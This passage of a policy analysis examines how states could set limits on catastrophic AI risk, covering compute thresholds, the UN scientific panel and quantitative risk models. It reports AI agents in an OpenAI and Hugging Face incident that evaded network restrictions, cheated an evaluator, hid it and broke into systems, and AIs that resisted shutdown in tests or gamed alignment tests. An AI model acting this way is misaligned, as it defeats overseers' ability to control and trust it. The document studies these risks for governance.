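Suppose that a model able to cause a catastrophe needs 10^27 operations today and states set a cap of 10^26. The margin is a factor of ten:

log 10 ÷ log 6 = 1.3 years, or about 15 months

The treaty's cap on computing power would be effective for about a third of the nearly four years that states took to agree on the Vienna Declaration after the Fukushima accident. After that, a developer could train a dangerous model and still comply with the treaty.

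The result depends heavily on the rate of progress. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year. At the other extreme, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, puts the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing model at between 16-fold and 60-fold. A commenter objected that this result depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, later developers could match them cheaply without much real progress. The table shows how many years would pass before a model that needs 10^27 operations today would fit under each limit:

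| Yearly gain in efficiency | 10^26 (compact's lower figure) | 10^24 (MIRI's ban) | 10^22 (MIRI's monitoring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The last column is the most worrying. If progress is sixfold a year, someone with $500,000 worth of 2025 chips could train the dangerous model in a week, without telling anyone, by about spring 2033. These figures are not forecasts, because the dangerous model may need more or less than 10^27 operations, and a cap might itself slow progress. Developers often need large training runs to find out which ideas work. Progress can also come in jumps that leave no time to react. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

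To keep the same protection at sixfold a year, states would have to lower a cap of 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Each reduction would outlaw training that companies had been doing legally, so their resistance would probably grow. The limit on unregistered chips would also have to fall from 16 to fewer than three after one year and less than one after two, when inspectors would be looking for single chips in private homes.

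### The drafters' replies

Supporters of compute thresholds, including Scholefield and colleagues, describe them as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer examination. This answers the objection that many large models are harmless, because an audit would clear them. But a dangerous model below the threshold would not be audited.

The obvious remedy is to revise the threshold often. Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would have states meet at least once a year to do so, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest a revision every couple of months. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a new model trained at the same limit would have the equivalent of about 35% more compute after two months and 500% more after a year. Frequent changes are realistic only if governments delegate them, as MIRI's draft does for 30 days at a time, though the United States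 or China could block the renewal.

A low threshold takes longer to become outdated as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 partly for this reason, and they would test models trained in the monitored range to see whether abilities are growing. But the ban would also cover many useful models that pose no danger with current methods.

MIRI's draft is also meant to stop the efficiency gains themselves. States would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and developers in the monitored range could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative, since capping compute alone would let AI keep improving through better algorithms. They think inspectors could enforce the ban because only about 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies, few enough to interview and track.

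That argument has weakened since November 2025. Scher and colleagues assumed that the AI systems of the time could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors only had to look for new training and could let people run existing models freely. Anthropic estimated that by August 2026, AI was leading about a quarter of its research and development. Under a treaty signed now, a state might be able to continue banned research with few people by running permitted models on registered chips. Inspectors would have to examine what those models were working on, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder.

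The compact combines compute with demonstrated abilities, but either way of combining them has a drawback. If a model must meet both conditions, the compact does not cover a very capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If either condition is enough, regulators must also test the abilities of smaller models, so the compute threshold saves them little work.

Companies have begun to propose limits based on other measures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so algorithmic progress would not erode it as it erodes a compute limit. But Kaplan warns that developers would then have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe. He prefers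 to combine three measures: the finished model's abilities in tests, its capacity to evade monitoring, and the share of AI development done by AI. Inspectors could not check any of these measures by counting chips, and Kaplan's proposal would depend on outside evaluators with access to the company's internal work.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) also proposes a compute limit, but on the share of a company's chips that it uses to make its models more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and more than half of the chips serve customers. A company would log all its chip use, and auditors would check how it had classified the work. Dean and Larsen concede that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but they think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. Better algorithms would not make such a limit obsolete as quickly, because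 a more efficient company would still have to keep most of its chips off work that makes its models more capable. The limit would slow progress, but it would not set a level of ability or risk at which a company has to stop.

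## The UN scientific panel as a source for negotiations

People who draft AI treaties disagree widely about how much computing power makes a model dangerous, and few governments have the expertise to judge who is right. The UN now has a scientific panel that could help them. Its mandate lets it describe the danger but not recommend a response. So far it has not estimated the probability of a catastrophe or proposed a threshold.

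### Two bodies, neither of which sets a limit

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses the evidence on AI's capabilities, benefits and dangers. The dialogue is a yearly meeting where all 193 member states can discuss the panel's findings with companies, researchers and civil society.

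The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. They serve three-year terms, independently of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. They come from 37 countries, including Russia and Iran, and only the United States, China and Germany have two members. The co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Euronews (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the panel would let every state "engage on an equal footing", whatever its technical capacity.

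The panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The resolution also confines both bodies to "the non-military domain". The panel can therefore study how terrorists might use AI to make a biological weapon, but not how an army might, and it cannot study AI in nuclear command systems. States that wanted to limit total risk would need another source for the military share, which may be large.

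The Dialogue also has limits. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a "non-negotiating format" that lasts two days a year and receives no new money from the regular UN budget. Because it does not negotiate, it cannot prescribe much, although Ressa told reporters at the launch of the panel's first report that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", where the Dialogue was about to meet (United Nations transcript). The UN has assigned the science to the panel and the discussion to the Dialogue, but, as after the Seoul summit, nobody has the job of choosing a tolerable level of risk.

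### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its first assessment, a preliminary report, in about six weeks and published it on July 1. The report covers benefits in medicine and farming as well as harms such as deepfakes. On catastrophic risk, the panel mainly finds that AI's abilities are improving faster than the methods for managing its dangers, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel knows of no reliable way to keep control over highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have already violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

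The panel's members do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is, partly because of gaps in the evidence. They agree that AI is lowering the expertise people need to develop biological weapons, but write that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". They also have little evidence on whether attempts to govern AI work. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, and found that the instruments' real-world effects are rarely measured.

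AI companies have begun to hold back models that exceed their internal risk thresholds. The panel points out that the companies define those thresholds themselves, "without standardized evaluation or external verification", and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel does not propose an alternative threshold.

One passage comes close to setting a limit. The members want rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting to ensure that society does not build and deploy "systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, this passage would probably rule out the frontier models already on sale, as the Manchester Compact's guardrail on control would. The members almost certainly did not mean it as a limit, because they define neither "potential" nor "catastrophic harm". Still, some negotiators could cite it as scientific support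 for a ban, and others could cite the evidence gaps as a reason to wait.

The panel calls this second problem the "evidence dilemma" because governments need evidence to act, but it may be too late by the time they have it. At the launch, Guterres drew the conclusion that the panel could not, saying, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

Annual reports will also date quickly. The panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over the year between two reports, that length would grow by a factor of:

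2^(12/7) = 3.3 at the slower rate, or 2^(12/4) = 8 at the faster rate

A capability threshold based on the panel's July figures could therefore be badly out of date before the next report.

Ressa described the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that when 40 scientists have to agree, they "build toward the center", and the most contested claims need the most evidence. This resembles the lowest-common-denominator problem among states. Consensus makes the findings harder for a reluctant government to dismiss, but a government that treats them as a best estimate will probably underestimate the danger.

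### The September brief on the Hugging Face incident

The panel can publish shorter briefs between its annual reports. The first, in September 2026, was about an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on hacking tasks got around network restrictions. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it and broke into parts of both companies' systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that no person directed the individual steps. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software tool not designed for communication between agents.

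*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Negotiators need a definition like this because a ceiling on the chance of losing control has to specify the event it counts. But the panel's definition does not specify scale, so it covers both an agent that engineers cannot stop for an hour on one company's network and one that nobody can ever stop. The word "reliably" also leaves open how often human control may fail, a question the Manchester Compact leaves open too.

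Bengio named three conditions that together could lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the incident. They could be the steps of a risk model, but the panel gives no probability for any of them. It also declines to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and warns that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Its restraint seems right, because one incident that people managed to stop shows that such a sequence can begin but is little basis for estimating how often it would end in disaster.

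The brief proposes no threshold either. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any. But scientists who find a danger this serious seem to struggle to describe it without suggesting a response. The UN's news service reported that the panel had called for stronger safeguards, and the panel member Qinghua Lu said in the press release, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

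According to the brief, no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognize every new pattern. This finding supports international cooperation whatever level of risk states prefer. Aviation agencies faced a similar problem with near misses, and they address it by pooling reports across a region.

### The Geneva Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue on July 6 and 7, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that Guterres opened it by listing his priorities: a child safety pledge, respect for human rights, guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centers by 2030.

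Some of Guterres's demands amounted to red lines. Under the pledge, no company could allow its AI to generate sexual images of children. He said machines may inform high-stakes decisions in justice, health care and policing, but "humans must decide". He also called for worldwide controls on autonomous weapons, a subject outside the Dialogue's mandate. None of these demands concerns the chance of a catastrophe from a frontier model. He came closest when he urged countries to "align on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility". A common way of measuring risk would make a shared limit easier to negotiate.

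Governments ranked capacity-building above safety in the consultation before the meeting, but the two priorities are connected, because a government that cannot test a model cannot check whether a foreign developer is keeping to a risk limit. According to the panel's preliminary report, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, and 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. Capacity-building could also be part of a bargain in which countries without frontier developers support a limit in return for training and access to AI.

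The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary. CADE lists the recurring themes as the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights, children and international cooperation, but not how much catastrophic risk to tolerate. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) records that, at an event immediately after the Dialogue, participants from civil society, companies and universities discussed red lines and "a principle of controllability" as commitments to pursue before the next session.

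That session will take place in New York in May 2027, informed by a fuller report from the panel. Brookings notes that the Dialogue has no mandate to meet again after that. Unless the General Assembly extends the mandate, states that want to discuss the panel's later findings will have to do so elsewhere.

### Dividing the work between scientists and governments

At the July briefing, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyze models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. He thinks that people distort the truth when they mix it with their preferences. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

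This distinction applies to setting a tolerable level of risk. It is a question of fact whether a new model raises the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 0.1% to 0.2%, even if nobody can answer it yet. But whether 0.2% is too much depends on how people value the model's benefits and the lives of later generations, and on who bears the risk. More knowledge of biology cannot settle that, so neither the panel's members nor anyone else can claim scientific authority for an answer.

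The usual model for this division of labor is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names it as the inspiration for an earlier report he led after the Bletchley summit. IPCC scientists estimate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit and still have a given chance of staying below a given temperature, and governments chose the temperature limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement. A reporter at the July briefing objected that describing the science had not worked for the climate. Bengio answered that the UN had created the Dialogue to handle policy, and he cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as a reason to separate science from policy more cleanly. Governments approve those summaries line by line, whereas the AI panel's findings need no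 one's approval. The AI panel can therefore write more freely, but governments can more easily disown text they never agreed to. Climate scientists also have the advantage of being able to compare their forecasts with measured temperatures every year.

Some researchers wanted the panel to go further. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a working group that would agree on a definition of risk and provide "possible thresholds". Camelli and de Mooij proposed a two-year process in which the panel would write technical briefs on safety thresholds. Diplomats would use these briefs to draft a text, revise it after regional consultations and submit it to the General Assembly. The co-chairs' reading of the mandate seems to rule out recommending one threshold, but the panel may still be able to set out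 several and describe the consequences of each.

Suppose that the panel's members disagree about a dangerous model. Some think that without safeguards it would create a 0.1% yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, others 1% and others 5%. The share of attacks that safeguards would have to stop then depends on both the estimate and the limit:

| Yearly risk that states tolerate | Estimate of 0.1% | Estimate of 1% | Estimate of 5% |
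|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 90% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.998% |

The scientists would supply the columns, and governments would choose a row. But somebody also has to choose a column. If states tolerate one in 10,000 and use the lowest estimate, because every member agrees that the risk is at least that high, they will require safeguards that stop 90% of attacks. If the highest estimate is the right one, the remaining risk is:

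0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5% per year

This is fifty times what the states meant to allow. Governments would also have to decide how cautious to be when experts disagree, because that is itself a preference. They could do so only if the panel published its members' full range of estimates as well as the points on which they all agree.

States could ask for such a table now, since the panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Its announced topics for future briefs include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but not risk thresholds.

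### Doubts about the panel's independence

Shared evidence helps negotiators only if rival governments trust it. In July 2026, a group of critics that included Jason Tucker and Virginia Dignum argued that the preliminary report had not established the panel's independence. In October, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) criticized the panel's "structural opacity" and questioned why it had chosen the Hugging Face incident for its first brief. The paper argues that the panel treats the breach mainly as a failure to align the models and gives too little weight to corporate oversight, and that this framing favors technical fixes over holding companies liable. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the July report, whose definition of AI leaves out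 the people who design and train it.

The criticism of the brief is partly fair. The panel did identify neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it called the agents' misaligned goals the "more insidious and grave concern". Both may have contributed, and the emphasis matters for a negotiated limit. If carelessness caused the breach, liability law might prevent the next one without any threshold. But if current training methods produce agents with goals of their own, a careful company could have the same accident, which would strengthen the case for limiting what models can do.

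The panel's scientific work is formally independent of the UN officials who run its secretariat. Governments could more easily question the impartiality of its co-chairs. Both back the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and Bengio told reporters that they take part in policy debates outside the panel. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and the two had to reach broad agreement with 38 colleagues, but a government that opposes red lines could use it as an excuse to reject an estimate it dislikes.

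The panel also depends on AI companies for evidence. Its September brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the evaluator METR, and wider research. At the July briefing, Ressa put independent access for measurement first among the changes that would help close the evidence gaps. Without such access, the companies subject to a risk limit would control much of the evidence on which that limit is based.

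## A common method for estimating catastrophic risk

Governments could see all of a company's evidence and still disagree about whether its model is too dangerous. Suppose governments agree that no model may add more than 0.1% to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Two of them assess the same model by multiplying three numbers: how many groups could attempt an attack, the chance that each group tries in a given year, and how much the model raises an attempt's chance of success.

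| | Capable groups | Yearly chance that each attempts an attack | Added chance of success | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10 | 1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| State B | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.002% |

State A estimates a risk five times the ceiling and would reject the model, while State B estimates a risk one-fiftieth of the ceiling and would approve it. Their estimates differ by a factor of 250 because the differences between their inputs multiply (5 × 10 × 5), even though no single input differs by more than a factor of ten.

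Two states could honestly reach different estimates. State A might count every extremist group with a trained biologist, while State B counts only groups that have already tried to obtain a pathogen. But a government that wanted to protect its own developers could also get the estimate it wanted by choosing inputs that are each defensible.

A shared method would remove much of the gap. The first two inputs describe the world rather than the model, so states could agree on one set of figures. The two results would then differ only fivefold, and testers could work on the remaining disagreement about what the model can do.

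### From a hazard to a probability

Analysts who build a risk model write down each step between a hazard and a harm, so that others can see where they disagree. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by the nonprofit SaferAI and outside experts, applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

The researchers first chose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropping combinations that were unrealistic or nearly identical. In one scenario, mid-level criminals break into a small company, steal its data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

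Next they divided each attack into stages, using a public catalog of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does, so modest help at each stage adds up. Suppose an attack has five stages and the criminals have a 60% chance of completing each one. If AI raises that to 75%, their overall chance of success triples:

0.6^5 = 0.078, or 7.8%

0.75^5 = 0.237, or 23.7%

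The researchers then estimated a baseline, which is the risk when attackers get no real help from AI. They used crime statistics and case studies that mostly predate criminals' wide use of AI. The baseline is hard to estimate because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks.

To connect the baseline to a particular AI model, the researchers used two sets of hacking tests, each with 40 tasks. They asked experts how often criminals with an AI able to solve a given task would succeed at a given stage. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part, and all nine worked on the ransomware scenario. That scenario had ten uncertain factors and five levels of test difficulty, so each expert made 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess and a lowest and highest plausible value, and said how confident they were that the true value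 lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons online and made all the estimates again.

Finally, to combine the answers, a computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplied the values. It repeated this many times, which gave a spread of possible results instead of a single number. These models estimate the expected damage per year in dollars. A model of mass-casualty attacks would estimate deaths, or the probability of exceeding some number of deaths.

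In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025. The researchers nevertheless advise against using their exact figures for decisions, partly because the results depend heavily on who provides the estimates. They also had an AI model simulate five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates of probabilities were within 15% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. For the ransomware scenario as a whole, the human experts' estimate of how much AI multiplied the risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimate.

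States that agreed on this procedure would also have to agree on how to read the spread. Suppose that 90% of the simulated results put a model's added risk at 0.01% a year and the other 10% put it at 2%. The median is 0.01%, well under a ceiling of 0.1%, but the average is:

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.209%

The model passes if the ceiling applies to the median and fails if it applies to the average. Real results can be similarly lopsided. In the ransomware study, a few very high values pulled the human experts' average above the 75th percentile of the results.

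### A Bayesian network for phishing

A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors joined by arrows, with probability tables showing how each factor depends on those pointing to it. Analysts can update the whole network when they learn something about one factor. In a January 2026 paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues sketched a network for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Its factors include how well AI writes and how good the email filter is, and its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

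They call the network illustrative, but they collected measurements that could go into one. In an experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in messages that AI had researched and written by itself, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI filter caught 97.25% of phishing messages. If the messages that get past the filter are as persuasive as the rest, the chance that an AI-written message succeeds is:

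(1 − 0.9725) × 0.54 = 0.015, or 1.5%

An AI-written message sent to a company with this filter would therefore be less likely to succeed than an ordinary one sent to a company without it. A test of the model's writing alone would not show this, so Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to account for defenses as well as capabilities. The calculation is optimistic, though, because attackers can keep rewriting a message until it gets through.

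The updating works by Bayes' rule. Suppose analysts give a new model a 20% chance of being able to write expert-quality attack code. A model with that ability passes a certain test 90% of the time, and a model without it passes 15% of the time. If the new model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.6, or 60%

If attacks succeed 5% of the time with expert-quality code and 1% without it, the estimated success rate rises from 1.8% to 3.4%. Two governments that started from the same network and saw the same test result would reach the same estimate.

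Analysts can build a network of this kind without a record of past catastrophes, by estimating the conditions that would lead to one. They have to update it constantly as attackers and defenders adapt. Jackson and colleagues also warn that some of the data come from security companies, which may exaggerate a threat to sell protection against it. The network often treats each stage of an attack as either a success or a failure, although a thief who copies half a database has still done harm.

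### What governments have measured together

Governments have tested AI models together but have not jointly estimated the probability of a catastrophe. The international network of AI safety institutes ran its first exercise in November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's model Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. In 2025 the network tested models' safeguards in ten languages and found them somewhat weaker in languages other than English. Another exercise that year examined the risk that agents might leak data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Its main purpose was to compare testing methods, because small differences in set-up can change an agent's score.

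This work concerns the third input in the two-state example, the help a model gives. Agreeing on the other two would depend on intelligence about terrorist groups, which governments seldom share in full.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that pre-release tests do not reliably predict what a model will do in use, and it gave no probability of catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio led the report, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies.

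The EU's code of practice tells companies to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, which assumes that such methods exist. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 that there is no agreement on what those methods are. Their paper on open problems covers how to structure risk models, which dangers to include, how to combine evidence, how to validate the results, and who should build and check the models.

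Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in risk management by cause. Some exist because scientists lack an answer, others because AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and others because companies don't do what experts already agree on. A treaty could address the last kind of problem immediately. For example, most companies do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and Stelling and colleagues gave most companies scores near zero for their commitments to look for unknown risks.

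Those omissions lower any total, because a scenario nobody models counts as zero. If a state models three catastrophic scenarios at 0.03% a year each, the total is 0.09%, just below a ceiling of 0.1%. A fourth scenario of the same size would raise it to 0.12%. A common method therefore needs a common list of scenarios and a rule for adding new ones.

China is outside the institutes' network, but Chinese experts have asked for something similar. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by a program with leaders from Beijing and Cambridge, calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Contributors included Alibaba Cloud and Huawei as well as SaferAI, so people on both sides already work with some of the same ideas. Risk models need data on incidents and near misses, but fewer than 30%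 of the 24 countries assessed in the report had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The objection that nobody can check the estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. People can estimate a probability from how often similar events have happened, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI. They can also derive one from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a guess expressed as a number. A forecaster's success in predicting ordinary events such as elections is weak evidence of skill at judging very rare ones.

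In the two-state example, if State A's estimate of 0.5% a year is right, the chance of ten years without an AI-assisted attack is 0.995^10, or 95%. If State B is right, it is 99.98%. Ten years without an attack would therefore surprise neither state, and neither would have to admit a mistake, even though their estimates differ 250-fold.

Forecasting groups also disagree. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on ordinary questions) put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap. At least one group must be badly wrong, and nobody can tell which from their past forecasts.

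A stated range of uncertainty doesn't solve this. In the SaferAI study, experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges, since their colleagues knew as much as they did. Some did so consistently, but for others the width of the range had almost no connection to the distance from the average. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.8.

Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports illustrate the difficulty. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and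 were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much wider access and reached a similar verdict on a different danger, that AI speeds up AI research beyond people's ability to manage it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was "very low".

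METR's agreement with Anthropic in these reviews is a judgment by well-informed people, which counts for something. It is not a check on a calculation. Anthropic argues in the August report that hidden, severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior nearly everywhere is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. A regulator with a numeric ceiling would have to translate these words. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the remaining risk could be as high as:

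0.05 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.02, or 2%

If "very unlikely" means 0.1%, the result is 0.04%. Both readings of the phrase are reasonable, and a ceiling of 0.1% lies between the two results. So even if METR agreed with the whole argument, that would not settle whether the models comply.

### Bounds, comparisons and cautious assumptions

One answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a regulator doesn't need the exact probability, only good evidence that it is below the ceiling. State B's estimate could be forty times too low and the model would still pass. For some steps in a risk model, testers can establish such a bound directly. If a safeguard stops n attacks out of n, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no more than about 3 ÷ n. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, they need:

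3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 attempts without a failure

AI systems can run that many tests quickly. But showing that the failure rate is below one in 100 million would take 300 million attempts without a failure, and the calculation holds only if the test attacks resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way outside tests. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to bound the risk of losing control with confidence, even over a period of months. She notes that companies report good results on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Bounds are therefore more credible for a specific safeguard against misuse than for a model's intentions.

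Comparing models avoids part of the problem. Suppose the two states assess a second model that gives attackers twice as much help as the first. State A's estimate rises from 0.5% to 1%, and State B's from 0.002% to 0.004%. They still disagree about the level of risk but agree that it has doubled, because each state's errors about terrorist groups change both of its estimates by the same factor. States could use such comparisons to decide which models need the closest inspection, or to require that no new model be riskier than the last.

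METR has begun to collect comparable evidence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month to assess the risk that agents would start operating outside their developers' control. In a June progress report, METR (2026) rated incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly exceeded what its user wanted and one for how deceptive it was. If every institute scored incidents this way, a rise in serious ones would be visible across companies and countries.

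However, a comparison can't establish whether a model's risk is below a ceiling, and it is less robust than it seems. The human and simulated experts in the SaferAI study estimated the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it, and their estimates still differed by more than a factor of ten.

A treaty could settle disagreements in advance by setting a cautious default, which would require states to use the highest credible value for any input they cannot measure. State B would then have to use State A's figures, and the model would fail the assessment until its developer produced evidence for lower ones. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who is best able to investigate, and stops developers from benefiting when an input is left unmeasured.

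The drawback is that caution multiplies across the inputs as quickly as disagreement does. Suppose three inputs are independent and equally uncertain, and the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. If a regulator sets each input high enough that the true value has only a 5% chance of exceeding it, the true risk has only about a 0.2% chance of exceeding the result. With ten inputs, the chance is far smaller. Harmless models would fail, and states would soon argue about which values are "credible". It would be better to use realistic ranges for every input and apply the caution once, at the end, for example by requiring 95% of the simulated results to fall below the ceiling.

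Analysts can also test a risk model on smaller events that do happen. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving a network the information available before a known incident and checking whether it predicts what followed. One candidate is a 2025 spying campaign in which, by Anthropic's account, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the hacking operations for a group backed by the Chinese state. A model that failed such tests would deserve little trust, while passing them would justify more trust mainly in its predictions about similar attacks. Predicting computer crime correctly would be only weak evidence that a model could predict engineered epidemics.

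### How nuclear engineers estimated accidents they had never seen

The best precedent for estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has not yet happened is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, before any large commercial reactor had melted down. The Reactor Safety Study started from possible initial faults, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. It also worked backward from a melted core to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had seen or could test each step, and the combined probabilities gave an estimate of about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

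Experts doubted the figure immediately. In 1978 a review group appointed by the regulator supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The following year, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania misread a small leak through a stuck valve, and part of the core melted. Although the study's total was doubtful, its ranking of the dangers was useful, because it had placed small leaks and human error above the dramatic pipe breaks that had most worried regulators.

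By 2011 the world had enough experience for a rough check. Five cores at large power plants had melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years:

14,500 ÷ 5 = 2,900

One melted core per 2,900 reactor-years is about seven times the rate in the study. The comparison is loose because the study covered only two American designs, but a sevenfold error is far smaller than the 250-fold gap between the two imaginary states.

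The three cores at Fukushima melted because one tsunami flooded the backup power. A calculation that treats failures as independent can be badly wrong when they share a cause like this. If two pumps each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in 10,000. If a flood also disables both once in 1,000 times, the true figure is about 11 in 10,000. AI safeguards have the same weakness. A developer might use a second copy of a model to monitor the first, and a trick that fools one may well fool both.

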